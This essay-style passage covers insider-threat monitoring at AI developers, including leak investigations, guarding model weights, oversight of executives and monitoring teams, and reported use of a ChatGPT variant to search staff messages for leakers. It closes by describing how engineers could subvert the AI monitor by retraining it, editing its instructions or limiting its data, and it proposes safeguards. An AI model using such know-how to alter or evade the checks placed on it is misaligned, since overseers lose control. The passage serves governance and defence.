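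OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said in a podcast interview that he had warned board members about weak protection against foreign theft, and that the personnel department had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He said he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle who was right, but staff who saw the dismissal may have concluded that raising security concerns was risky.

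Much of the disagreement about monitoring disappears if a developer treats logging access to the weights separately from reading staff messages. Logging every access protects against theft, which a company can't undo, and reveals almost nothing about employees' private lives. Reading everyone's messages causes most of the side effects of monitoring and adds much less protection. A developer can log access for all staff and read someone's messages only when a person outside the security team agrees that there is a specific reason.

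### Who monitors executives and the monitoring team

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence. Bunn and Sagan recount that he searched the FBI's internal database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. They also cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, and they recommend especially strong monitoring of people who know how the defences work. An AI developer could log every search its investigators make and send the log to someone outside their team. It could also require a second person, from another department, to agree before anyone closes an alert.

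A company should also test its monitoring team without warning. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had been cheating on mock attacks for years. Its managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers to expect. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded when they had been shot. The contractor received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. This resembles a falsified safety evaluation more than most espionage cases do, because the managers and guards all gained from a good result, and anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the site was well defended.

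Executives are harder to monitor because the monitoring team works for them. A chief executive can close an inquiry, cut the team's budget or order it to investigate a critic. The team needs a way to send alerts about executives directly to a committee of independent directors or an outside auditor. That committee or auditor should also have to approve any search of a whistleblower's messages. This works only if they can read the team's records directly, because an executive who controls what they receive can leave things out.

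### AI models that watch staff

OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by the news site The Information, which relied on one unnamed source. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to this version, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and identifies who had access to them. The Decoder says it is unclear whether this has caught anyone.

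Such a system could have many messages to process. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, reports that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss work. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator to detect insider threats by correlating data from various sources, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers*.

A list of the people who had access to a leaked document isn't enough to identify the source. If 200 employees could open the document and one of them was the source, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being that person before any other evidence is considered. The source may also be someone who isn't on the list but learned the contents from a colleague. The search works the same way whether an employee sold a trade secret or told a journalist about a falsified test, so it could expose a whistleblower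 as easily as a thief.

AI models might reduce false alarms by reading the context of an alert, such as a message in which a manager asks for the files. If a model cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without missing more of the malicious staff, the company of 5,000 would have about five false alarms alongside its four or five real ones. A developer could test its model by planting invented cases among real records and counting how many it catches.

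At an AI developer, some of the monitored staff know how to alter the model that monitors them, a problem most employers don't have. Engineers who can retrain the model, edit its instructions or limit the data it receives could make it overlook a friend's misconduct. The developer should therefore keep the model's files out of reach of the teams it monitors, require two people to approve any change, and compare some of its results with those of another company's model.

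Altering the model may not take technical skill. Whoever writes its instructions can add a line that exempts executives or targets everyone who has contacted a regulator. An outside auditor who can read the instructions and the record of searches could catch either change.
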